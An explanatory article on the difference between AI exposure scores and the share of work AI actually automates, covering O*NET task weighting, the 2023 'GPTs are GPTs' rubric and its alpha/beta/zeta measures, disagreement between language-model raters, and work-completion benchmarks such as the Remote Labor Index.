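# Why AI exposure scores are not shares of tasks automated

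## What an exposure score and an automation share are

An AI exposure score measures how much artificial intelligence could affect a task or an occupation. Academic economists, AI companies and international agencies publish these scores to show which kinds of work AI is likely to change. An automation share is the fraction of work that AI performs, or could perform, in place of people. The two are easy to confuse because both tend to appear as percentages and start from the same lists of tasks.

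*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimates that large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), combined with software built around them, could make people much faster at 47 to 56% of US work tasks. The paper calls a task exposed if a person with access to the AI could finish it in half the time or less, at the same quality, so an exposed task still involves a person. When the estimate is shortened to "half of all tasks are exposed to AI", readers often wrongly conclude that AI can do half of all work. If all tasks took equally long, and AI exactly halved the time on half of them, people would save a quarter of their hours. Even that saving assumes software that in many cases nobody had yet written.

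The word "exposure" causes some of the confusion. In a talk covered by Stanford HAI's *Assessing the real impact of automation on jobs*, the economist David Autor said that exposure "is not a very useful term" and that it invites the thought that "if you're exposed, you're hosed". People who hear that a job is 80% exposed picture 80% of it disappearing, according to Alex Imas's newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* The researchers who make the scores mostly warn against this reading. But in *AI Exposure Scores*, Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) followed the 2023 figures into later policy work and found that it did not always include the limits Eloundou and colleagues had spelled out.

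### O\*NET and the averaging of task scores

Most of this research starts from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. O\*NET breaks each occupation into tasks, and each task is a line of text. For example, gambling cage workers "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons", and online merchants "deliver e-mail confirmation of completed transactions and shipment". The current release came out in August 2026, according to O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026). O\*NET's *Task Statements* file lists 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation.

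Workers and occupational experts rate each occupation's tasks for importance, relevance and frequency, and O\*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the results for 911 occupations. A task is core if it reaches 67% on relevance and averages at least 3 out of 5 on importance. Otherwise it is supplemental. O\*NET's *Task Categories* lists seven frequency bins, from yearly or less to hourly or more. None of these ratings measures how long a task takes or how much pay goes to it. Answering a phone call and analysing a dataset can both be daily tasks, even though the call may take only two minutes.

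To score an occupation, a researcher scores each of its tasks and takes a weighted average. Eloundou and colleagues' main measure gives a task 1 if the language model alone would halve the time it takes, 0.5 if halving the time would require extra software, and 0 otherwise. Core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. There is no standard way to choose the weights. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier methods, five of which don't try to capture time. Some researchers weight tasks by importance, which can differ from time spent. Barbers, for example, rate both sterilising their instruments and cutting hair as highly important, but presumably spend far more of the day cutting hair.

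Getting from occupation scores to a figure for the whole economy takes a second set of weights, usually the number of people employed in each occupation. Often the published figure is a count of workers in occupations that score above some threshold, rather than an average. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) puts 30.1 million US workers, or 23%, in occupations that score above 0.5 on one version of its index. That count is a poor guide to the amount of work involved, because an occupation whose score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 adds its entire workforce. The paper's occupation scores do weight tasks by estimated time, but it still describes them as "not the share of an occupation that will be automated".

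### The automation share

An automation share needs two numbers for every task:

A = Σ wᵢ aᵢ

Here the weight wᵢ is task i's share of all the work under discussion, so the weights add up to 1. The fraction of task i that AI does without a person is aᵢ, which runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). A is the sum of wᵢ × aᵢ over all tasks, which gives the fraction of the work that AI does.

The choice of weights matters. In an imaginary law office with three tasks, AI can do all of the filing and write half of the contracts from start to finish, but it cannot advise clients.

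| Task | Part AI does alone | Hours a week | Pay per hour | Pay per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing documents (clerk) | 1 | 10 | $20 | $200 |
| Drafting contracts (paralegal) | 0.5 | 20 | $30 | $600 |
| Advising clients (lawyers) | 0 | 70 | $60 | $4,200 |

Weighting by task count gives each task a third, and the automation share is 50%. Weighting by hours lowers the share to 20%, because advising fills 70 of the 100 hours. Weighting by pay (wage-bill weighting) lowers it to 10%, because the lawyers' hours are also the best paid. All three weightings are valid. The count describes the variety of things AI can do, hours describe people's time, and pay comes closest to the economic value of the labour, as far as wages reflect it. The hours and pay shares differ only when people on different wages do the tasks, so they are equal within an occupation that has a single wage.

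An exposure score for this office would be a fourth number, 67%, because filing and drafting both qualify under a rule that counts a task as exposed if AI can at least halve the time it takes. The score can also stay the same when automation increases. Suppose AI improves until it can take over 40% of the advising. That is less than half, so the exposure score stays at 67%, but the pay-weighted automation share rises from 10% to about 44%.

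Real occupations show gaps this large between the exposed share of tasks and the exposed share of working time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the hours by combining O\*NET's task frequencies with a language model's judgments of which of two tasks takes longer to do once, then solving for durations that fill a seven-hour working day. For massage therapists, 44% of tasks are exposed but only 16% of working time, because AI can help with treatment plans, records and referrals, but they spend most of the day giving massages. For forest and conservation workers, the shares are 29% of tasks and about 4% of time. For actuaries, the time share is higher, at 89% compared with 37% of tasks, because calculating premiums and analysing statistics take up most of the week. Of the 25 most exposed occupations under the usual core-and-supplemental weights, 11 drop out of the top 25 when tasks are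 weighted by time. Nine of those 11 are clerical or customer-service jobs.

These hours are estimates, and the check on them was small. Ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations ranked their own tasks by length, and their combined rankings agreed moderately with the computed ones. This is weak support for the exact 89%, but it seems safe to conclude that the weights can more than double a figure or cut it to a seventh.

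Scores weighted by pay can also be misread. Project Iceberg's *The Iceberg Index*, from a group at MIT, scores occupations by the share of wage value attached to skills in which AI shows technical capability. The project explains that a score of 12% means 12% of the occupation's wage value and "not 12% of jobs". The headline of Fortune's *MIT report: AI can already replace nearly 12% of the US workforce* (2025) nevertheless presented the figure as a share of workers, though the article notes that the index does not forecast layoffs.

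The weights also have to describe the work as it was before automation. Once AI has fully taken over a task, people stop spending hours on it, so a weight based on current human hours falls to zero and the task drops out of the sum. An office that had automated nearly everything would then have an automation share near zero. Anyone comparing two years also has to say which year's mix of tasks they are using.

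### Possible, profitable and actual automation

In the definition of aᵢ, "AI does" could mean what AI is able to do, what an employer would profit from having it do, or what it is doing now. An automation share must state which it means, because the three can differ widely. Exposure scores mostly concern the first. They "capture only what AI could do", as the International Labour Organization's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) puts it, and leave out whether firms would find it profitable. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) looked at the profitability of automating tasks exposed to computer vision (AI that interprets images) and estimated that, for individual firms, only about 11% of the pay going to those tasks is worth automating. This is not an upper limit, since the figure rises substantially if deployment is economy-wide, and including language models would extend it to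 other kinds of task. On current use, an OpenAI study described in Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) found that workers in the most vulnerable jobs, such as data entry and bookkeeping, use AI for only a fraction of what it could theoretically do. The automated part is smaller still, because using AI for a task is not the same as handing the task over to it.

Even a fully specified share of work is not a share of jobs. Imas points out that if AI takes over one of the 20 tasks in someone's job, that person still has 19 to do, and may do them better with the extra time. OpenAI's *Modeling AI jobs transition* therefore adds two questions to technical exposure: whether a person remains central to delivering the work or answering for it, and whether demand would grow enough, if the service got cheaper, to absorb the productivity gain. On that basis, OpenAI estimates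 that about 18% of US jobs are at relatively high risk of automation.

### Four sources of scores, four units

Researchers calculate exposure scores in four ways. The first is to have people or language models label each task statement according to written rules, which gives a share of tasks. The second is to compare the wording of AI patents and tasks, as the economist Michael Webb did in 2020 by matching verb-noun pairs, and rank occupations by the overlap, which gives a percentile. The third is to link AI applications, such as image recognition, to the human abilities each occupation uses, which gives a standardised index of how far an occupation is above or below the average. The fourth is to sort people's conversations with a chatbot by the work task each one resembles, which gives a share of conversations.

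Only the share of tasks closely resembles an automation share, and it lacks both proper weights and any value for aᵢ. An occupation at the 90th percentile has more patent overlap than most others, but AI might be able to do 5% of its work or 95%. An index value of zero means average exposure rather than no exposure. A task that makes up 2% of chatbot conversations could be a tiny part of what employers pay for, or a large part that people do with other software. The ILO brief rescales every measure to run from 0 to 1 so that it can compare their rankings, and notes in a footnote that this does not make the measures equivalent. Rescaling is sensible for comparing rankings, but it produces numbers that look like percentages.

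### Why the difference matters for takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest part of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it. Arguments about how fast this could happen depend on the automation share, because the work people still have to do limits how much total output can grow. If AI does half of the work, measured in hours, the same people can produce at most twice as much, provided they can all move to the remaining tasks and the mix of tasks stays the same. At 90%, the limit is ten times as much, and at 99%, it is a hundred times.

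Treating "half of tasks exposed" as today's automation share therefore assumes that AI has already doubled the speed of those tasks, which may not have happened. A 2023 score used as an upper limit on what AI can do leads to the opposite mistake, underestimating AI, because the score stays fixed while the systems improve. Towards the end of a takeoff, the scores can't show how much work is left for people, because a halved-time rule gives the same mark to a task that AI makes twice as fast and a task that AI does entirely alone. An occupation in which every task is exposed could have half its work left for people, or none.

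## Exposure rated by people and language models

The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, which Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania released in 2023. The journal *Science* published a later version in 2024. The researchers had people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, apply the halved-time test to thousands of work tasks. Most misreadings of the results stem from the researchers' choices about how to rate the tasks or add up the ratings.

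### The tasks and the raters

The researchers used a release of O\*NET with 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. O\*NET also links many of these tasks to 2,087 broader activities, which several occupations can share. For example, "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both gambling cage workers cashing checks, which involves handling money in person, and online merchants e-mailing confirmations, which requires only a computer.

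People mostly rated the broad activities. The researchers labelled the ones that clearly required physical work, and hired raters labelled the rest, plus some individual tasks. The hired raters knew language models well from reviewing their output for OpenAI, but they did not come from a wide range of occupations and mostly could not see which occupations an activity belonged to. The researchers then combined the activity labels into a label for each task.

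GPT-4 rated every task together with its occupation. The researchers adjusted the wording of its instructions to bring its labels closer to a set of human labels, so some of the agreement between people and GPT-4 comes from that adjustment. Both the people and GPT-4 read a line of text and judged how much time a worker with access to AI would save, without trying out the tasks.

### The four labels

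The rubric (the written rules for rating) has four labels.

| Label | Rule | Example in the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI would not halve the time at equal quality | Repairing products that fail an inspection |
| E1 | A chatbot alone would at least halve the time | Applying theory to create new computer technology |
| E2 | A chatbot alone would not, but software built on the same model could | Booking a table at a restaurant |
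| E3 | AI could halve the time if it could also handle images | Reading text from PDFs |

The researchers used E3 only to make rating easier and merged it into E2 for every analysis. "Equal quality" means that the person who receives the work would not notice, or would not care, that AI had helped.

Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% cut-off "somewhat arbitrary". They chose it partly because raters would find it easy to understand. They also guessed that real time savings would be smaller than the estimates, and a high cut-off left some room for that.

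Some of the rules for E0 have little to do with time. Raters had to give E0 to any task that requires using the hands or walking, depends on precise measurement, or must be done by a human under the law. The rubric also allows AI to recommend, but not make, decisions that affect someone's livelihood, such as hiring or grading. Raters who were unsure had to choose E0.

### Alpha, beta and zeta

To turn the labels into numbers, the researchers defined three sums:

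α = E1

β = E1 + 0.5 × E2

ζ = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of tasks with each label. The researchers treat α (alpha) as a lower bound on exposure and ζ (zeta) as an upper bound. β (beta) is their main measure, and always falls exactly halfway between the other two. Averaged over all tasks, the results were:

| Measure | Rated by people | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.15 | 0.14 |
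| β | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| ζ | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The widely quoted estimate that AI could make people much faster at 47 to 56% of tasks is therefore ζ, the highest of the three measures. Subtracting α from ζ gives the share of tasks labelled E2, which is 32% for the human raters and 42% for GPT-4. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the exposed tasks therefore counted as exposed only because someone could build suitable software. The raters did not have to find a product that did the job or estimate what one would cost.

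The 0.5 in β is unrelated to the 50% time saving, which E1 and E2 tasks must both meet. E2 tasks get half a point because using AI for them would take additional investment, but the researchers did not measure how much investment or how likely firms were to make it. A weight of 0.3 or 0.7 would fit that reasoning just as well, and with the human ratings it would change the average from 0.31 to about 0.25 or 0.37.

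### What "80% of workers" counts

The paper's main finding is that around 80% of US workers could have at least 10% of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have at least half affected. The researchers calculated β for each occupation and added up the workers in occupations that reached each level. The 80% is therefore a share of workers, and it includes people who could have as little as 10% of their tasks affected.

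The phrase "10% of their tasks" is also imprecise, because β counts E2 tasks at half weight. In an occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, β reaches 10% with two E1 tasks or four E2 tasks. An occupation with 20 E2 tasks scores 50%, the same as one with ten E1 tasks and ten E0 tasks. Workers in the second occupation could use a chatbot to at least halve the time on half of their tasks straight away, while workers in the first could not do so on any task until someone wrote the software.

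The choice of measure matters even more at the 50% level. Under α with human ratings, 3% of workers have over half of their tasks exposed, compared with up to 49% who have half or more exposed under ζ. Eloundou and colleagues report a similar gap in the *Science* version, where they estimate that 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% once current and likely future software is included. The headline figure of 19% falls between these extremes, at a point that depends on the 0.5 weight.

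The two headline numbers also can't be used to work out how exposed the average worker is. If 20% of workers had no exposed tasks, 61% had exactly 10% of their tasks exposed and 19% had exactly 50%, the headline would be correct and the average would be about 16%. The headline would also be correct if those same groups had just under 10%, just under 50% and 100% of their tasks exposed, but the average would then be about 51%.

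### Why an exposed task still needs a person

Summaries of the paper often replace "affected" with a stronger verb. Tech Brew (2024) reported the *Science* version as a finding about tasks that generative AI "could perform". Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where one of the authors teaches, listed interpreters, poets and proofreaders among the occupations "with the highest likelihood of LLMs performing their functions". The scores do not measure likelihood, and the raters were not asked whether AI could perform anyone's functions. The mistake is common enough that Imas gives "what share of a job's tasks can AI do?" as the typical definition of an exposure index.

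In their rubric, Eloundou and colleagues give prescribing medication as an example of an E2 task, even though a human still makes the final decision. The task counts as exposed if AI can halve the doctor's time by helping with the steps that lead up to a prescription. A hospital could therefore use AI for every prescription it writes and still need a doctor for each one. The example is borderline, because another rule assigns E0 to tasks that involve collecting information to make a final decision rather than to inform one, and a strict rater might have labeled prescribing E0.

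The paper defines exposure as a stand-in for potential economic impact, without separating AI that helps workers from AI that displaces them. Some scores on its list of the most exposed occupations are 100%, but the list carries a note that a high score does not necessarily mean AI can fully automate the tasks. Under the ζ measure, the human raters labelled 15 occupations "fully exposed", including mathematicians and tax preparers. GPT-4 labelled 86, including accountants, journalists and climate change policy analysts.

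However, when the authors checked the rubric on their own labels, they found that the 50% cut-off corresponded closely to whether AI could do the core part of a task, or nearly all of it. If that holds in general, many exposed tasks are closer to automation than "twice as fast" suggests. But the rest of the task may be the part that an employer most needs a person for, as with the doctor's decision. The authors also don't give a figure for how close the match was. Their finding is a reason to expect that AI could do a good deal of the work in many exposed tasks, but it is a poor basis for estimating a percentage.

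### A job with five tasks

The difference between the scores and the hours saved is easier to see in a small example. Suppose a job has five tasks that take eight hours a week each. One is E1, two are E2 and two are E0. Then:

α = 1/5 = 0.2

β = (1 + 0.5 × 2)/5 = 0.4

ζ = (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6

The labels are compatible with all of these outcomes:

| What AI does | Hours saved | Share of the 40-hour week |
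|---|---|---|
| Halves the time on the E1 task | 4 | 10% |
| Halves the time on the E1 task and both E2 tasks | 12 | 30% |
| Does the same, and saves 40% of the time on both E0 tasks | 18.4 | 46% |
| Does the E1 task and both E2 tasks alone, and nothing else | 24 | 60% |

The second row assumes that the software exists and that AI exactly halves the time each exposed task takes, which is the natural reading of the rubric. The worker saves 12 hours, or 30% of the week, which is half of ζ. The share of tasks automated from start to finish is zero because the worker still does part of every task. β is 0.4 throughout and, as expected, matches none of the rows. It combines the AI available at the time with software that might be built later, so it doesn't describe the job at any one moment.

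Even the 12 hours don't show how much of the work AI does on its own. AI might write a whole report that the worker then spends four hours checking, or the worker might write every line, twice as fast as before, with AI suggesting how each sentence should end. Both save the same time, but AI has taken over the writing only in the first case.

In the last row, ζ does equal the share of hours automated, because AI does the exposed tasks completely and contributes nothing to the others. Anyone who reads "60% exposed" as "60% automated" is assuming that both conditions hold.

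### How the scores can run low

The third row of the table shows an error in the opposite direction. The two E0 tasks add nothing to any of the scores, yet AI saves 6.4 hours on them, more than the four it saves on the E1 task. Because a 49% time saving counts as zero and a 50% saving can count as a full point, the scores will miss most of the time AI saves when it helps modestly with many tasks.

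A graded scale avoids some of this. The rubric in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) sorts time savings into five bands: up to 10%, 10 to 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, and more than 75%. It records a saving of 40% in the middle band and puts savings of 60% and 90% in different bands. The scale still measures how much faster a person would finish, so even the top band includes tasks that need someone's attention.

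The 2023 scores can also be too low because they are old. The rubric describes a model that takes in at most 2,000 words of text. The image system it adds under E3 cannot read precise measurements from a picture or work with video. When the raters labelled the tasks, ChatGPT used GPT-3.5 models, though the authors also had GPT-4's abilities in mind. Today's chatbots read long documents and images without extra software. Each task moved from E2 to E1 for that reason would add one task to α and half a task to β, and leave ζ unchanged. A task rated E0 because no plausible software could halve the time it takes would raise all three measures if a chatbot can now halve that time on its own.

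Lund and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models, to try to show how far AI has advanced since 2023. They find that the best models of 2026 score about 26% higher than GPT-4 did. The index has no natural zero, so this doesn't mean that AI can do 26% more work, or that exposure scores should rise by a quarter. The increase does confirm that the raters were judging technology that is now well out of date.

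### The separate automation index

Eloundou and colleagues also produced a second, less famous measure that comes much closer to an automation share. It asks what part of a task AI could complete at high quality, and grades the answer from T0 to T4. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, sets out the grades and the different numbers that researchers have attached to them. (The study comes from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that estimates the effects of economic policy.)

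| Grade | Part of the task AI could complete | Eloundou and colleagues' code | Arnon's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| T1 | Up to 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| T2 | 50–90% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| T3 | 90–99% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| T4 | All | 1 | 1 |

The codes in the third column are evenly spaced steps that make the index easy to compare with other measures, not percentages. For instance, T3 has a code of 0.75, but it means that AI could do at least 90% of the task. The economist Daron Acemoglu read the codes as percentages and left out T2, which is a large part of why his estimate of exposed work is about half of Arnon's.

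Arnon instead uses roughly the middle of each band from T2 upwards, and counts T1 as zero. He averages the tasks within each occupation, weights occupations by pay, and estimates that AI could automate work worth 40% of US labour income. The original codes give a similar total, 38%. Counting T1 tasks as 0.25 instead of zero raises the estimate to 48%.

The bands are wide enough to leave the share of a single job that AI could complete uncertain. If the five tasks in the earlier example were graded T3, T2, T1, T0 and T0, AI could complete between 28% and 48% of the work. The codes give 30% and Arnon's values give 33%, both near the bottom of that range.

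Using the automation index, Arnon calculates that AI could perform only about 1% of US jobs entirely, without significant human oversight. For more than a quarter of employment, it could do 90 to 99% of the work. The 1% figure is lower than one might expect from GPT-4's rating of 86 occupations as fully exposed.

For calculating an automation share, the index gives a rough value for aᵢ, the part of each task that AI could do, but this value is still judged from a written description. The index does not specify what the last few percent of a T3 task consist of. If AI can do 95% of a task but a person has to check all of the result, the employer may save much less than 95% of the time the task takes.

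A newer rubric, from work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, makes that distinction directly. It keeps the labels T0 to T4 but changes what they mean. At T3, AI can do 80 to 100% of the task well, but a person has to oversee it because of legal liability, customer expectations, or the risk of a rare but catastrophic mistake. At T4, AI does the whole task, nobody routinely needs to check it, and people are not liable for its errors. Prescribing medication could stay at T3 even if AI wrote every prescription perfectly. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), which quotes the rubric, also simulated in more detail how AI would be used for each task. It found lower exposure than the rubric had given, because the simulation identified obstacles to adoption that ratings based on short descriptions had missed.

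### How the 2023 scores are used today

Studies published in 2024, 2025 and 2026 still start from the 2023 scores. Lund and colleagues trace a sample of these studies, from universities, AI companies, research organisations and governments. Some take the scores second-hand. A 2026 study by Heck and colleagues, for example, cites two later papers that use the scores but not *GPTs are GPTs* itself, so a reader would have to go back two steps to find the 50% rule that defines "exposed".

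A study that only needs to separate more exposed occupations from less exposed ones can reuse the scores even if their levels are quite inaccurate, as long as the ranking is roughly right. Humlum and Vestergaard used the scores this way to choose which occupations to follow in a study of chatbot use in Denmark. Policy analyses go wrong when they treat the level of a score as the amount of work that AI can do now. Lund and colleagues note that policymakers want to know which workers need protection and how labour markets will adjust, and that the scores were not designed to answer either question on their own.

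Using the scores in another country involves more guesswork, because the tasks describe American jobs and researchers have to match American occupations to local ones. Humlum and Vestergaard could include only the occupations with a clean match. In a study of the United Kingdom, Serôdio had to assume that matched occupations were equivalent. Even in the United States, the task list has changed since 2023, as O\*NET has added, dropped and re-rated tasks over twelve quarterly updates.

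Updated scores would still have limits. Lund and colleagues report that three models from 2026 gave widely different average scores when they applied the same rubric. The method also assumes that a job is the sum of its listed tasks. Eloundou and colleagues warned that if this is a poor description of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". Some tasks can't begin until others are finished, and the list may leave out some of what makes a person good at a job.

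The definition of exposure tends to get shorter when it is repeated. Lund and colleagues give the 50% rule in the body of their paper, but in the summary they describe exposure as the percentage of tasks a language model "can assist with". The shorter version would include a task on which AI saves five minutes in an hour, which the 2023 raters were told to mark as not exposed.

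## How well the ratings hold up

An exposure rating is a judgment about a line of text, so one way to check it is to see whether another rater agrees. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three newer language models rate the same set of O\*NET tasks using the 2023 rubric. The highest average score was 3.6 times the lowest.

### One rubric, three models

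GPT-5 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 from Google and Claude 4.5 from Anthropic each rated the tasks. The rubric, task descriptions and processing of the results stayed the same, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, so only the rater changed. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and the models agreed on only 57 to 73% of the task labels, as *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) notes. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two raters who assigned labels at random, in the proportions GPT-4 used in 2023 (44% E0, 14% E1 and 42% E2), would agree on about 39% of tasks.

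The gaps can be wider for single occupations. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 scored economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 as just over 50% and Claude as 80%. Claude also gave high scores to chief executives and factory supervisors because it rated AI as good at managing people, while Gemini scored the same jobs very low. The rubric distinguishes between recommending decisions and making them, and a rater could put much of a supervisor's job in either category, so both scores are consistent with it.

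Cut-offs make the disagreement larger still. One model put 3% of occupations in the "high risk" group and another put 51% there.

Accounts of the study don't agree on what its main numbers measure. The abstract describes the 3.6-fold gap as a difference in mean exposure, and Northwestern University describes 14% to 51% as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. But in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin describes the same two figures as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". Even a specialist writing about her own work can apparently swap a share of tasks for a share of occupations. (A VoxEU column from May 2026, *When the Ruler is Made of the Thing it Measures*, also covers this study, so it isn't a second replication.)

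Part of the disagreement could reflect real progress in AI. GPT-5's scores averaged about twice GPT-4's, and newer models are trained on text about newer AI systems. But progress can't explain the gap between Claude and Gemini, which are about the same age. The Financial Times reports that the scores from GPT-4, the oldest of the models, came closest to how people were actually using AI, although the newer models' scores may reflect uses that people haven't taken up yet.

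An automation share can't depend on the rater in this way. Once the tasks, the weights, the date and the meaning of "AI does" are fixed, the share has one value. At most one of the three averages could equal it, and the ratings don't show which. Averaging the three would give a steadier number, but still an average of guesses about which tasks AI could do in half the time.

The choice of rater also affects research that uses the scores. Yin and colleagues estimated AI's effect on employment by comparing changes over time at different levels of exposure, and repeated the analysis with each model's scores. In the data on individual workers, the size of the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold. In the county data, the estimates ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a statistically insignificant rise. In an article for IZA World of Labor, Yin describes this as losses turning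 into gains, which slightly overstates the result because the estimated gain is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Yin and her co-authors recommend that researchers report results from several models. They also warn against updating the 2023 scores by running the old rubric through a new model. If the average rises, nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from better AI and how much from the new model's tendency to give higher scores.

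### Rubrics on which models agree

Different language models' ratings are sometimes much closer than this. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* uses a different rubric, for rating how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success). The occupation scores from its main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, have a correlation of about 0.97 with those from two other models, where 1 would mean the scores rise and fall exactly in step. The three models' average scores are also close, at 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1.

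In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job advertisements, fourteen models rated exposure to language models with a reliability of 0.81 out of a maximum of 1. This statistic falls when one model scores everything higher than another, so the models must have been fairly close in their scores as well as their rankings. When the researchers matched the results to American occupations, they correlated with Eloundou and colleagues' ζ scores at 0.73 to 0.77, which is high for measures built from different countries, languages and data.

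The trouble may therefore lie partly in the 2023 rubric, whose hard cut-off turns small differences of opinion into different labels.

Agreement among the models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from much of the same text. If that text exaggerates what AI can do in an office, the ratings from all fourteen models could be too high.

### How much unbuilt software should count

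Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the design of an index and the choice of rater matter. They had seven openly available models label 18,796 tasks under an updated version of the rubric, which describes a 2026 chatbot that can browse the web and use office software.

Each model rated the tasks twice. One run supplied only basic descriptions of the task and occupation. The other added news and research passages about AI, facts about the working conditions, and an instruction to break the task into steps and base the label on whichever step dominates the time. The researchers then combined the seven models' scores in two ways, either counting all the models equally or choosing weights that brought the result closer to records of what people use Claude for. This gave four counts of the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5:

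| | Models count equally | Weights fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Basic descriptions | 69.0 million | 49.9 million |
| Added context | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |

The 2023 GPT-4 scores give 36.2 million. The largest count is more than twice the smallest, even though the models and rubric are the same in all four cells.

The new ratings differ from GPT-4's mainly on tasks that would need extra software or the ability to handle images. GPT-4 put 41% of tasks in that group, while the seven models put 12 to 24% there when they had the added context. Six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed (E1) than GPT-4 did.

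This makes the worker counts depend heavily on the half point given to E2 tasks. Under the 2023 scores, 5.5 million workers are above the line if E2 tasks get no points and 74.1 million if they get a full point. The new index's figure of 30.1 million would become 8.6 million with no points or 45.0 million with a full point. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because that depends on what the index is for. A measure of what AI does today should give no points for software that nobody has built, because that software does no work.

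The new index mostly ranks occupations in the same order as the 2023 scores. The rank correlation is 0.92 when E2 tasks get the usual half point, but it falls to 0.54 when they get nothing. Some scores also change a lot. Court reporters drop from 0.96 to 0.21, and paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86.

The new scores are not reliable enough to treat as correct. The seven models are fairly small and were judging systems more capable than themselves, each model rated a task only once per run, and the researchers had no independent human labels to check against. The four counts are better evidence of how much an exposure figure can vary than of what it should be.

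### Testing AI on finished work

Another approach is to give AI a job and see whether the result is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, does this with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analyses. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's, and the project counts as a success if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good, as described in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

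When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of 240 projects, up from six, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, an earlier figure of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish.

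Better models account for only part of the increase from 2.5% to 15.8%. The newer agents also had larger budgets, better tools and a second AI agent that criticised the work and sent it back for changes. This setup is a fair test of what AI can do now, but the increase is a poor measure of how much the models themselves improved.

The index reports its success rate as an "automation rate", and it is much closer to one than an exposure score is, because the AI has to produce the whole result. It is still not an automation share for the economy, or even for remote work, because the projects come from 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelancing site Upwork. They also exclude anything that involves physical labour, direct dealings with clients or a long wait to see whether the work succeeded, which leaves out customer service and tutoring.

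The success rate also counts every project equally. Half cost $200 or less, but the average is about $633, so a few expensive projects make up much of the total value. An agent that completed only the cheap ones could have a high success rate but replace little paid work. Scale Labs also reports the dollar value of the projects each agent completes, which addresses this problem within the sample.

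Counting every failure as zero, by contrast, lowers the figure. A nearly finished animation scores the same as an empty file, even if a freelancer could fix it in an hour. Of the projects that agents failed in the original tests, 46% had poor-quality work and 36% were incomplete (some had more than one problem). The index doesn't measure how much time a person would have saved by starting from those attempts.

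Even a successful project does not always save money. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, most of what a freelancer would charge for a typical one. Only about one in six projects succeeded, so a client would also have to check every result to find the ones worth keeping.

GDPval, a test from OpenAI, covers tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors. Expert graders compare the AI's work with a professional's, and at the test's launch in 2025 they rated the best model's work as good or better about 47% of the time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, describe the result as AI being able to "match or outperform up to 47 percent of industry professionals". That wording could suggest that AI was better at the job than nearly half the people who do it, but the test compared individual pieces of work.

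In the same year, the best AI matched professionals on 47% of one set of tasks and 2.5% of another. Both tests measure how often the AI's work is at least as good as a person's, so much of the gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Many Remote Labor Index projects need several kinds of file, such as a 3D model with matching images, and half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Neither percentage can safely be applied to work in general, because the tasks weren't chosen to be a representative sample of it.

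In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, expect progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness. But they conclude that high scores would not mean AI could automate digital professions from end to end, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. Someone has already worked out what the client wants, gathered the files and written the brief, which is a good part of the work in many jobs.

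The Remote Labor Index also provides a rare check on AI as a judge of AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it until its overall success rate for some older models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%. On newer models it was far too generous:

| Model | Success rate judged by people | Success rate judged by AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

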